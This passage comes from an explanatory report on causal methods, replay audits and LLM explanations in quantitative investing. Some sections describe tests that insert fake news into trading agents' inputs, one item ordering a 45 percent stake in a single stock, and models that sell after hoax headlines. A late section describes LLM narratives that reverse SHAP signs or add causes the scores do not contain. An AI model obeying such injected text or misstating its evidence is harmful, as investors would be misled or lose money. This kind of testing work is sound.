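López de Prado and Zoonekynd used the resulting graph to decide which variables belong in each regression. To explain the growth factor in one US model, they controlled for its causes but not its consequences, and the regression explained 7.8 percent of the variation. Including the consequences raised this to 8.5 percent, so an analyst choosing by fit would have picked the regression that López de Prado and Zoonekynd consider wrong. They also list 26 cases in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient. For example, in the model for Chile, growth's coefficient in a regression explaining earnings yield went from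 0.082 to −0.028, while the share of variation explained rose from about 10 to 23 percent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 26 cases are really 13, because each appears twice with identical numbers, once for the long-term version of a Barra model and once for the short-term version. Some of the coefficients are tiny; one went from 0.0003 to −0.0003. The regressions use one factor to explain another, so they don't show that any fund lost money by controlling for a collider.

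The label "collider" also depends on the graph, which includes every arrow that appeared in at least a third of the 85 models, so it could include arrows that most of the models lack. If the true arrows ran from the supposed collider to the other two variables, that variable would be a confounder, and the coefficient that López de Prado and Zoonekynd call biased would be the right one.

Their checklist for investors is useful even to someone who doubts the evidence. Investors can use it to ask whether the researcher drew a causal graph, which alternatives the researcher ruled out and why, and how strong a missing confounder would have to be to reverse the result. A manager who can answer these questions has at least written down assumptions that others can challenge.

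### Replies from the critics

Investors can build a good portfolio without knowing any causes, according to Rodriguez Dominguez (2025), in *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?*. The argument starts from a counterexample. Let β be a feature's true effect, and suppose the analyst leaves out a confounder that partly offsets it. The estimated effect is then

β − αγ

where α measures how strongly the confounder falls as the feature rises, and γ is the confounder's own effect on returns. If β is 1 and αγ is 0.4, the estimate is 0.6, which is too small but has the right sign. The sign reverses only if αγ is larger than β.

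Rodriguez Dominguez also shows that a portfolio's Sharpe ratio equals the best achievable one multiplied by the alignment between the forecasts and the true expected returns. Alignment works like a correlation, adjusted for risk. If the best achievable Sharpe ratio is 1.2 and the alignment is 0.5, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 0.6. Performance therefore declines gradually as the forecasts get worse, and turns negative only if the alignment is negative.

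This refutes the claim that causal models are necessary, since one counterexample is enough. But it reassures an investor less than it might seem to, because nobody can observe how well today's forecasts align with true expected returns. A backtest can estimate that alignment only if the future resembles the past. In the demand example, the forecasts align well with returns until index funds start buying. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that causal analysis is valuable for stress tests and for monitoring changes in the market, and it is such a change that makes the forecasts in the example fail.

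*Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), a CFA Institute blog post replying to López de Prado and Zoonekynd, argues that associations are useful when investors can't observe what drives returns, but that ignoring a well-understood mechanism wastes information. For example, investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. A model that includes this mechanism can show a crash risk that a regression on data from calm years would miss.

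The two sides mostly disagree about how to build portfolios. Whichever is right, the causal question matters to an allocator deciding how far to trust a forecast under new conditions, but it is hard to answer reliably.

### What the tools can establish

A **natural experiment** is an outside event that changes one variable for reasons unrelated to the confounders. Suppose an index provider picks companies by lottery, and each purchase by index funds adds an amount I to momentum. A researcher can estimate momentum's effect on next month's return by dividing I's effect on that return by I's effect on momentum. In the demand example this gives 0 ÷ 1 = 0, the correct answer, even without data on Z. The method assumes that I is unrelated to Z and affects next month's return only through momentum. Real index providers don't hold lotteries, and companies that have grown quickly are more likely to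 qualify, so the assumption can easily fail.

Even a good natural experiment answers a limited question. *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* (Haddad, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what such experiments can show about investors' demand when they move money among many assets at once. If index buying raises a company's price by 3 percent, and some investors respond by switching to similar companies, whose prices rise by 1 percent, the measured effect is the difference, 2 percent. That difference doesn't show how much the similar companies rose, so it can't show what would happen if everyone bought more of all these companies. The paper shows that answering that question requires data on how whole groups of assets move over time. Its results assume that investors substitute in the same way among assets with the same observable characteristics.

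**Event studies** compare a stock's return around some news with the return it would normally have had, so their accuracy depends on the estimate of that normal return. If a stock usually moves 1.2 percent for every 1 percent in the market, and it rises 4.2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is 3 percent. If 2 points of that came from an industry-wide rise for another reason, the news accounts for only 1 point.

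Many researchers use very short windows, such as the 20 minutes around an announcement, to keep out other influences. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (2024) points out a flaw in this reasoning. If prices never responded to other economic forces within a short window, they wouldn't respond to them over a year either, because a year is a series of short windows. The paper derives other conditions, none of them about the window's length, under which a simple regression still recovers the effect of the news. Even then, the result shows how prices reacted to the announcement, not that a signal will earn money next month.

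**Double machine learning** is for cases where the analyst has data on many possible confounders. One model predicts the feature from these variables, and another predicts the return from them. The analyst then regresses the unexplained part of the return on the unexplained part of the feature. To avoid overfitting, each model makes predictions only for data it wasn't trained on.

If the controls include Z, the method gives the correct answer of zero in the demand example. But if the analyst can only measure demand as Z plus noise with a variance of 1, the slope on momentum falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so two-thirds of the false effect remains. The method assumes that the controls capture every confounder and contain no colliders. If an analyst included C from the collider example, even the most accurate machine learning would return the false slope of −0.5.

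**Causal discovery from time series.** A cause can't come after its effect, so the timing of data rules out some arrows. In the demand example, next month's return can't have caused this month's momentum. The oldest method, Granger causality, tests whether a variable can be predicted better from its own past and another variable's past than from its own past alone. López de Prado and Zoonekynd note that by this standard, a rooster causes the sun to rise. Momentum would also pass the test in the demand example without causing anything.

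Newer methods apply tests like those in the PC algorithm to past and present values together. The standard versions assume that the data contain every common cause and that the graph doesn't change over time. Rodriguez Dominguez thinks the second assumption is often false in markets, because investors adapt.

**Causal Shapley values** use a causal graph to decide what happens to missing features. Ordinary conditional SHAP calculates the average forecast for stocks observed with R = 1, while the causal version calculates what the average forecast would be if someone set R to 1 and the effects followed through the graph.

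The result depends heavily on the graph. The table uses the earlier model, f = R + R×M, and the same stock, with R = 1 and M = 1. The correlation between revisions and momentum is 0.8.

| Assumed graph | Score for R | Score for M |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions drive momentum | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Momentum drives revisions | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the average forecast is 0.8 when neither R nor M is known. Setting R to 1 raises average momentum to 0.8 and the forecast to 1.8. Setting M to 1 leaves revisions at their average and gives a forecast of 0. R therefore adds 1 if it is set first and 2 if it is set last, for an average of 1.5.

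All three graphs produce the same data if the features are normally distributed, so no test on R and M alone could show which row is right. A manager who reports causal Shapley values should also report the graph and why they chose it. Like other Shapley values, the scores describe only the model's forecast.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers mostly test causal methods on artificial data. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating causal machine learning, explains that real data contain no correct answers to check the methods against, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without a treatment.

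The largest test with a link to investing is the 2024 causal discovery challenge from ADIA Lab, a research institute connected with the sovereign wealth fund ADIA. Nearly 2,000 people registered. Participants had to classify each variable in artificial datasets by its role relative to a treatment X and an outcome Y, such as confounder or collider. With eight possible roles, random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

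According to the winner's account, *Adia Lab Causal Discovery Challenge*, participants could train on 25,380 datasets with known causal graphs. Each dataset had 1,000 observations of 3 to 10 variables. The winning program scored 76.7 percent, averaged over the causal roles, while traditional methods such as the PC algorithm scored about 40 percent. *Causal Role Classification* (2026) reports that a student later scored 80.8 percent on the public leaderboard.

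These are good scores for a hard problem, but an investor needs higher accuracy. If a program classified each variable correctly 76.7 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would correctly classify all eight variables other than X and Y in a ten-variable dataset only 12 percent of the time. Mistaking one confounder for a collider can bias a regression. The low score of the traditional methods is also a reason to be cautious about the Barra graph, which one of them produced.

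The winning program learned from thousands of datasets that the organisers had generated in the same way as the test data. Financial markets have no such collection of solved examples. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *ML4C*, also point out that this kind of training can do no better than guessing if the answer isn't identifiable.

The most careful work on stock prices concerns market impact, which is how much a trade moves the price. In *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) simulated a market where hidden information affects both traders' orders and the price. Informed traders buy because they expect a rise, so a simple regression attributes price increases to their orders that would have happened anyway. The regression overestimated the effect of trading by about 68 percent when the hidden information was most influential. It underestimated the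 effect by about 43 percent when the information had no direct effect on the price, because orders that come and go move the price less than sustained buying does.

Thumm and Chen trained a neural network on many simulated markets with different amounts of confounding. They then tested it in a separate market simulator, where they could run the same market with and without a large order. The network's estimate of the order's effect averaged 0.38 times the price's volatility before the order. The measured effect averaged 0.28 times that volatility, with a 95 percent range of 0.05 to 0.50.

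Thumm and Chen also applied the network to real cryptocurrency and Nasdaq data, but they don't claim to have identified the causal effect there. The data can't determine it because some information is hidden and there is no natural experiment, so the network relies on assumptions built into its training. The effect is identified only if real markets work like the simulated ones. Thumm and Chen state this condition, which makes their work easier to judge than a stock-prediction model that is called "causal" because its developer chose the inputs with Granger tests.

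*FinInvest-GTCN* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a much weaker claim to be called causal. It describes a neural network that predicts the return and risk of venture capital investments from company data, links between companies and changes over time. To explain a prediction, the system removes the part of its internal representation associated with a factor, such as a regulatory approval, and recalculates the forecast. Tan and colleagues call the difference an approximate causal effect. For a financial technology start-up with a predicted return of 8.2 percent, the system attributed 4.9 points to a regulatory approval.

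This procedure intervenes on the model, not on the company. If a network had learned the slope of 0.5 in the demand example, removing momentum would cut the forecast for a stock with M = 2 by 1.0, and the system would report a causal effect of 1.0 even though the true effect on the return is zero. Tan and colleagues did train the system to match effects from expert labels or analyses made after the event, but they don't explain how those sources separated causes from coincidences. At best, the network learned to reproduce the experts' or analysts' opinions about causes.

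To test the explanations, they trained a second model only on the time periods that the system marked as important. Its error was 2.90, compared with 3.55 for randomly chosen periods and 2.51 for the full model. This shows that the marked periods help predict returns, but a confounded signal would do that too. The error measure is also questionable, because it divides each squared error by the model's own estimate of risk, so a model can improve its score by predicting more risk. On ordinary squared error, the advantage over the best competitor was smaller, 0.74 against 0.79.

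The investment results don't depend on whether the system's explanations are causal. In a 12-month simulation, the portfolio the system chose returned 18.7 percent, and the comparison portfolio returned 14.5 percent. The improvement was 4.2 percentage points, not the 18.7 percent given in the paper's abstract.

*Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava, 2025) makes more modest claims, which are better supported as a result. It combines SHAP and counterfactuals with estimates of how a chosen treatment affects a model's output or its error. In a credit example, halving the amount applicants asked for raised the model's output by 0.06 on average, a slight shift towards approval. For share-price forecasts, the treatment can be a deliberate change to the input data, with the size of the forecast error as the outcome.

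Because the researchers choose which inputs to change, these experiments identify effects on the model. When the researchers instead compare groups that already differ, they have to adjust for confounders, and they assume the causal graph needed to do so. An investor could use H-XAI to learn that a forecasting model becomes unreliable when prices are missing from its data, but not to learn why a share price should rise.

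### Obstacles in real markets

Hidden common causes, or confounders, are an especially serious problem in investing because the signals are so weak. If a confounder is the only link between a signal and returns, the correlation between them equals the confounder's correlation with the signal multiplied by its correlation with returns. In the stock-selection study by Rasekhschaffe, the correlation between forecasts and later returns was at most 0.010. A confounder with a correlation of 0.1 with each could produce all of it. Analysts can rule out a confounder strong enough to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, because that link is so much larger, but they can hardly ever do this for a stock signal.

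Markets also provide few independent observations. The artificial datasets in the ADIA Lab challenge had 1,000 observations each, which would take 83 years to collect from monthly data. Natural experiments are even rarer. If the return of a newly added index member varies by 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 100 additions to distinguish an average effect of 1 percent from zero. They would need more if several companies from the same industry were added at the same time.

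An effect may have changed by the time researchers have enough data to estimate it. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) reports that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an abnormal 7.4 percent on average in the 1990s, but by less than 1 percent over the past decade. The effect shrank even though index funds came to own a much larger share of the market. An investor who correctly identified and understood the effect in 1999 could still have lost money by relying on it in 2015.

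Traders who learn about a signal also change it when they trade on it. In the demand example, a stock with M = 2 has an expected return of 1.0. If other investors buy it today and push the price up by 0.6, only about 0.4 is left for anyone who buys afterwards. But those earlier purchases also raise the stock's recent return to 2.6, so the model's forecast rises to 1.3 even though most of the profit is gone.

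Feedback can also work in the other direction, when a popular belief attracts money and the money makes the belief come true for a while. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, argue that because of this feedback, one-way causal graphs describe markets poorly. If investors' interest raises prices and rising prices attract interest, the data may look the same whichever came first, and only an intervention could distinguish the two cases.

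A fund could experiment with its own orders by randomly varying their size or timing and comparing what happens to prices. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) develops statistical tests for such experiments. The results would show how the fund's trading affects the price, but not why the stock should have gone up without that trading.

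## What can be learned by replaying a decision with altered inputs?

A firm can rerun a past investment decision, though not the market in which it was made. If it kept the model and the data, it can run the same inputs through the model again, then change one and see whether the fund would still have bought. The investigator chooses the change in advance, usually because someone has asked about it, rather than searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

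Papers from 2017 and 2018 proposed this method, and researchers have since tried it on trading agents and other financial software. It is simple to apply to a fixed formula but much harder with a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

### Recording a decision and running it again

The procedure has five steps:

1. When the model makes a decision, store the inputs exactly as it received them, the model version, its settings, any calls to outside tools with their results, and the output.
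2. Run the model again on the unchanged inputs and check that the decision comes back.
3. Change the inputs according to a rule written down in advance.
4. Run the model on the changed inputs and compare the results with those of the unchanged run.
5. Report the rule, which changes reversed the decision and which did not.

Replaying the decision with unchanged inputs first tests whether the original decision can be reproduced. If it can't, either the record is incomplete or the model's output varies between runs, and either could also explain whatever happens after an input is changed. The record has to cover everything the decision depended on. For a fund like Rasekhschaffe's, which compares each forecast with the day's average, that includes the data on all the other stocks.

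The replay must also use the inputs the model had at the time. Suppose R was 1 when the example model bought the stock, but the data supplier later deleted a duplicated analyst forecast, lowering that day's R to 0.7. A rerun on the corrected database gives 0.7 + 0.7×1 = 1.4, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that someone had overruled the model.

Revised data can also make a model look better than it was. Companies restate earnings, and statistical agencies revise figures for growth and employment, often months later. A test that uses the final figures gives the model information that no investor had on the day of the decision.

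*TRACE*, the system that predicts share-price movements from a network of companies, events and news, dates every fact and limits each prediction to facts from that day or earlier. But dating facts cannot remove what a language model learned in training. The test covered 2023, and the system's language model, Qwen QwQ-32B, was released later, so its training data may have described the price movements it was supposed to predict.

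### The rule for changing inputs can decide the answer

With R = 1 and M = 1, the example model, f = R + R×M, forecast 2, above its threshold of 1.5, so the fund bought the stock. Suppose an allocator asks whether the fund would still have bought it if analysts' revisions had been slightly weaker, at R = 0.8.

If only R changes, the forecast is 0.8 + 0.8×1 = 1.6, and the fund still buys. But suppose revisions and momentum have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example. A stock with revisions 0.2 lower then tends to have momentum 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 lower. With M at 0.84, the forecast is 0.8 + 0.8×0.84 = 1.472, and the fund doesn't buy.

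| Change | R | M | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R falls by 0.2, M stays the same | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | Buy |
| R falls by 0.2, M falls with it | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.472 | Don't buy |
| M falls by 0.2, R stays the same | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Buy |
| M falls by 0.2, R falls with it | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.512 | Buy |

If momentum moves too, the fund stops buying once R drops to about 0.81, instead of 0.75. A manager who wanted the purchase to look robust could therefore choose the first rule, which holds momentum fixed, and truthfully report that the fund would still have bought after a fall in revisions.

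Which inputs should change depends on the allocator's question. If the allocator suspects a typing error in the revisions data, only R should change, because correcting a database would not have moved the share price. If the allocator wants to know what would have happened after a weaker quarter, momentum should probably change as well. Estimating how far momentum would have fallen requires causal evidence, because a correlation isn't enough.

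The figure of 0.84 also assumes that this stock's momentum stays 0.2 above the usual level for its revisions. Across all stocks with R = 0.8, momentum averages 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model would buy about 35 percent of them. An investigator who drew replacement momentum values from those stocks would report that percentage instead of a yes or no.

Another option is to borrow values from the asset's own past. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) replaced six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date and left the current price and date unchanged. Each borrowed value is realistic on its own but may not fit with the current price. For example, a 20-day average from a time when the price was half as high could appear beside today's price.

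The input that matters most may be something other than market data. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency. Agents in the second group saw a list of the three assets that had gained the most. Assets just inside the list were 1.75 times as likely to be bought as those just outside it, although their market data were similar. A replay that changed only prices could miss this effect, so an investigator should also try changing the length and order of any list the agent sees.

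### Why the same inputs can give a different decision

The example formula gives 2 every time, but a language model may answer the same input differently, partly because it picks its words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and setting it to zero is meant to remove it. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026), answers can still vary at zero because providers process requests in batches of changing size and because of small numerical effects.

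Replies to an identical request can vary widely. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending one request 50 times with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random choices. The first three replies contained three different computer programs, and only 18 of the 50 replies were fully correct.

Agents' decisions can also vary between runs because agents look things up, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed can't stop a web page or a database from changing. Differences also build up over time, since an agent that bought in January starts February with a different portfolio from one that didn't. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) ran trading agents five times under identical settings on daily Bitcoin data for 2025, and warns that one different trade early on can lead to entirely different decisions later, even at temperature zero.

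One solution is to store the model's replies and play them back. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes software that records everything an agent sends to and receives from the outside world. During a replay, the software cuts off the network and returns the stored replies. All 250 replays, across five kinds of task, matched the original runs.

Playback of this kind shows an auditor what an agent did, but not what it would have done with other inputs, because the language model makes no new decision during playback. If someone changes the momentum figure, the stored reply is still the one the model gave for the original figure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore requires replay software to check each request against the record before returning a stored reply. The changed momentum figure would fail this check, so the auditor would know that the model has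 to run again.

Running the model again brings the variation back. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recording system, warns that hosted models change over time, so running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. A sensible compromise is to use stored results up to the point of the change and a live model after it. *Chronicle* (2026) has a similar aim in software testing, where a developer changes one component of a recorded run and holds the rest fixed.

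The compromise fails if the changed input leads the agent to look up something it didn't look up before. Suppose weaker revisions prompt the agent to check the company's debt. The record doesn't include the debt figure from the decision date, and today's figure would be the wrong one to use. The firm therefore needs an archive of data as it stood on that date, including data the agent didn't originally use.

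### What counts as the same behaviour

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out a framework for comparing repeated runs. An investigator can compare any of the following:

- the final decision
- which tools the agent used
- the order in which it used them, including repeats
- what it asked each tool
- what each tool returned

Two runs that used the same tools in the same order also used the same set of tools, but the reverse isn't true. The final decision needs a separate comparison, because runs with identical tool sequences can end in different decisions.

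The main measure is unanimity:

unanimity = cases in which every run matched ÷ all cases

Khatchadourian calculated it for 2,957 recorded runs of two invented tasks. In one, an agent investigated a transaction alert, then dismissed it, escalated it or investigated further. In the other, it fixed a faulty data record, escalated it or set it aside. Each task had 50 cases, and agents worked on each case three or eight times. None of the cases involved an investment, and the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

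On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run for 84 percent of cases but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 percent. It used the same set of tools, regardless of order and repeats, for only 56 percent. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, all three runs set the record aside but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. A manager who looked only at the decisions would have missed this difference.

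A smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, repeated its sequence of tools more often than its decision, on 92 percent of the transaction alerts compared with 86 percent. In three cases, the decision changed even though the sequence never did.

High agreement can also be an artefact. When the software couldn't read an agent's decision, it recorded a default answer, and the logs don't distinguish defaults from real decisions. Another model, Granite 3.3, scored 100 percent on every measure for the transaction alerts, but it never used a tool, so its tool sequences matched only because they were all empty.

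Newer models show the same gap. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on similar cases in July 2026, running each case three times per model. The table gives the average percentage of runs that matched the most common result for their case. This measure is more lenient than requiring all runs to agree, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

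| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Sequence of tools | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Sequence, requests and results | 51.5 | 45.0 |

Some of the differences are trivial, such as a reworded note to a colleague. Others change the evidence the model finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs, but worded one search differently. The search found nothing in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two. All three runs ended in the same decision.

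An accurate account of one run may therefore not describe the next. If a trading agent checked a company's debt before buying its stock, an investor can't infer that it always does. Mandl and colleagues recommend deciding before a run which properties of the result matter. For example, a fund might treat two runs as equal if the agent buys nearly the same amount of the same stock in both, and require a debt check each time.

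Agreement between runs can't reveal a gap in the records. Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the agreement score stayed perfect because the same calls were missing each time. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half of the runs. Comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, detected them in all 48.

Decisions that are the same across runs can still be wrong. One model chose "investigate" in all three runs of a case where the rules required it to escalate.

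### How many runs it takes to credit an input

Suppose an agent buys a stock in 90 percent of runs and declines in 10 percent, with nothing changed. If the runs are independent, the chance that k of them all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

The chance that all runs agree is 73 percent for three runs and about 43 percent for eight. The agent is equally consistent in both cases, but eight runs give more chances to see a difference. Khatchadourian uses this calculation to show why a fair comparison of two systems needs the same number of runs for each.

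A single altered run proves little. If an investigator lowers R and the agent declines to buy, the change may be responsible, but the agent declines in one run out of ten even when R is unchanged. The investigator therefore has to compare many runs with the original R and many with the lower R. If lowering R cuts the chance of buying from 90 to 50 percent, about 20 runs of each kind give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a cut from 90 to 70 percent with the same probability takes about 60 of each.

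Real trading agents can be much less consistent than this. Barton and colleagues captured 416 situations that their agents had faced and gave them to three current models. In one version of the test, the models had to trade, and each chose a trade three times for each of 280 situations. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90 to 95 percent. The models might have been more consistent if they could have declined to trade.

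The changes did not measurably worsen the results, but only because the models' choices were about as good as random ones. Anyone honestly explaining a trade by an agent that varies this much would have to mention that another run would probably have produced a different trade.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to find which step caused a bad outcome. The method returns to one step, lets the model choose again without changing anything, continues to the end, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original choice at that step probably mattered.

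Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. Suppose an agent reads the news, decides to buy and then places the order. Choosing again at the order step changes nothing, because the agent has already decided, so the method identifies the decision.

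Shah uses Shapley values for failures that occur only when two mistakes happen together. In a simulated case where two of three steps had to go wrong, the method gave those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero. Shah tested the method only on simulations with known answers, and the method doesn't yet handle tools with real effects, such as placing an order.

The best example from investing is Steward, a group of nine agents that managed a simulated $100,000 account on live market data from April to September 2026. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steward stored its complete inputs for 95 percent of 1,632 calls to language models. A review of its losses led to a proposed instruction to limit a purchase when recent economic news was strongly negative. The researchers replayed ten mornings that had led to bad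 purchases and five others, with and without the instruction.

They also reran the original instructions on the same inputs, and the typical stock's share of the portfolio moved by 1.8 percentage points. The new instruction moved no stock's share by more than this kind of variation, so they concluded that it had no effect. Without the unchanged reruns, they could have mistaken a one-point cut for evidence that the instruction worked. The experiment cost $17, but with so few cases it could have missed a small effect.

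A second instruction told one agent to recommend acting or waiting when it had missed the same opportunity on three or more evenings. The agent followed the required form in 5 of 20 relevant replays with the instruction and in none of 20 without it. This is fairly weak evidence, because the 20 replays came from only ten evenings. The agent raised about as many missed opportunities with the instruction (25 of 64) as without it (26). The replays also showed why the agent usually didn't follow the instruction. Its inputs didn't include a count of earlier misses, so it couldn't determine when the instruction applied.

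### Changing the past to expose memorised outcomes

A language model tested on old data may have been trained on what happened next. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested for this by altering the historical data given to five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They used ten large US companies, such as Apple and Tesla, and chose 30 dates for each between January 2022 and June 2023. They removed or rewrote major events, replaced price histories with averages or random paths, and changed technical indicators and measures such as the price-earnings ratio.

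Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same after the inputs were altered, depending on the agent. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly recited remembered patterns instead of analysing the data. That is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it. Suppose an agent outputs "buy" 80 percent of the time regardless of its input, and "hold" and "sell" 10 percent each. Two independent answers would match 66 percent of the time, even with no memory of the stock. Some of the alterations may also have been too small to justify a different decision, such as lowering R from 1 to 0.8 while leaving momentum unchanged.

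The agents' predictions stayed the same 82 percent of the time when the inputs were altered, but we also need to know how often they stayed the same when nothing changed, and that figure is missing. If it were 85 percent, the alterations would have had almost no effect. If it were 100 percent, the alterations would have changed nearly a fifth of the predictions.

Two other tests by Li and colleagues are more convincing. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered between 85 and 93 percent of questions about past prices and market events, depending on the type of question. The five agents' returns were also 50 to 72 percent lower in the second half of 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, than in mid-2021, although the market rose by just over 13 percent in both periods. Luck could account for part of the fall, because the test compared only one period before the training data ended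 with one after.

Li and colleagues also built a system meant to avoid memorisation, and its predictions stayed the same in only 24 to 34 percent of altered cases. They present this as a success, but they designed the system to make that percentage low, and two random choices among "buy", "sell" and "hold" would match about a third of the time. A useful system should change its answer when the evidence justifies it and otherwise keep it.

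A cleaner test changes only the company's identifier. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model price data for Chinese shares. When the data included stock codes, the model recommended buying one company as a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in the data described the company's business. That description must have come from training. When the researchers hid the codes and kept the numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials. These refusals could mean that the recommendation depended on what the model had learned about the company in training, or only that the model avoids stocks with unfamiliar codes. Swapping the codes of two real companies would separate these explanations.

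To check that hiding names and dates worked, the researchers also asked ten language models to identify the stocks from the disguised data. The best model's first guess was right only 3 percent of the time. Anyone who removes information from an input should run a similar check. Hiding the identities changed the agents' reasons more than their results. When one model could research stocks freely, its typical loss was 2.1 percent with real names and dates and 1.8 percent without them.

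Deleting evidence tests whether a system depends on the reasons it gives. *TRACE* deleted evidence for a random 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of predictions, with at most one deletion per prediction and all other settings unchanged. These deletions reduced the system's accuracy.

A stronger test would also delete a news report that the system had not cited, since losing any information might reduce accuracy. The system also had little accuracy to lose. It was right 55.1 percent of the time, and always predicting a rise would have been right on 51.2 percent of the days in the data.

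Investigators can also add false evidence to a replay. Feng and colleagues inserted fake news items into Steward's stored inputs for ten mornings, including one that ordered the system to put 45 percent of the account into a single stock. The agent that chooses the holdings followed none of the fakes in 30 replays. But three language models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) sold their whole position after reading either a fake headline or a hoax press release that had cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 2000. The two studies used different systems and different fakes, so a system that resists one kind of false news may still act on another.

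### What replay leaves out

Like a counterfactual explanation, a replay tests how the model responds to altered inputs, but it doesn't test how the market would behave. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly argues that a successful replay in an audit shows that a record is consistent with itself, but doesn't show that the outside world is still the same.

Replay also cannot show how prices would have responded to a different order. If the fund's purchase pushed the price up by 0.3 percent, the recorded prices include that rise, so a replay of the following week without the purchase would still give the model prices that the purchase helped to create. *CrashGym* (2026) notes that historical data lack the outcomes of actions nobody took, and uses a simulated market to supply them. Wang and Saxena also used a simulated market, to study many agents at once. With 400 agents, one fake headline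 caused a crash in every run, which a replay of a single agent could not have revealed. Such results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real market.

Even small practical details can make a replay's result differ from the real one. When Feng and colleagues applied Steward's recorded decisions to later prices, the resulting portfolio gained 12.2 percent, while the actual account gained 5.0 percent. Much of the difference arose because 180 of the account's 492 orders expired or were cancelled before they could go through. The researchers also warn that replays of 14 to 20 cases can show differences in behaviour but can't rank versions of a system by return.

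Access to the model is a more basic obstacle. A saver whose trading agent runs on a company's hosted model can't freeze that model, and the company may withdraw it before anyone asks about a trade. A fund can avoid this by running its own copy of a model. In Khatchadourian's tests, two small models on local computers repeated their decisions and tool calls exactly in every case that produced usable records, with eight runs each. The task required the same four steps each time, so an agent that chooses its own steps might vary more. A small local model may also be less capable than the best hosted ones.

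A fund that prefers a hosted model can run a standard set of replays, with both unchanged and altered inputs, on the day of each important trade, while the model is still available. Cost needn't prevent this, since Barton and colleagues paid $8.25 to run one Qwen model through all 416 situations, though the same test with Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61. An allocator could agree the rules for altering inputs before investing and choose which trades to examine afterwards, so the manager would have to keep complete records for every trade.

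## Can a written rationale from a language model serve as the explanation?

Most investors will read a paragraph, often written by a language model, and will never see a replay or even a chart of SHAP values. The index-fund experiment showed that such text can steer investors towards the worse fund as easily as the better one, so it matters where the text comes from.

A language model can explain another model's forecast by putting that model's scores into words, or it can make the recommendation itself and then explain its own choice. Anyone who has the scores can check the first kind of explanation against them. The second kind has no such record, so researchers compare it with how the model behaves or try to look inside the model.

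### Putting another model's scores into words

When the example model buys the stock with R = 1 and M = 1, the Shapley values are 1.5 for revisions and 0.5 for momentum. A faithful narration would be, "The forecast is 2 points above an average stock's. Analysts' revisions account for 1.5 points and momentum for 0.5."

If the feature-importance scores are poor, a language model's explanation of them will be too. With correlated features, one version of SHAP gives momentum a score of only 0.1. That score is misleading, and a fluent sentence about how little momentum mattered would make it more convincing. The language model can also misreport good scores. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* cites the audit in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, where a language model writing credit-risk reports reversed the signs of SHAP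 values, left out dominant features and mentioned features that were not in the evidence.

The hardest error to notice is a cause that the language model has added. Suppose it writes, "Momentum contributed because investors are still catching up with the company's good results." Nothing in the scores is about investors, so the model must have added that reason. The error is hard to notice because the added reason makes the sentence read like a better explanation than the numbers alone.

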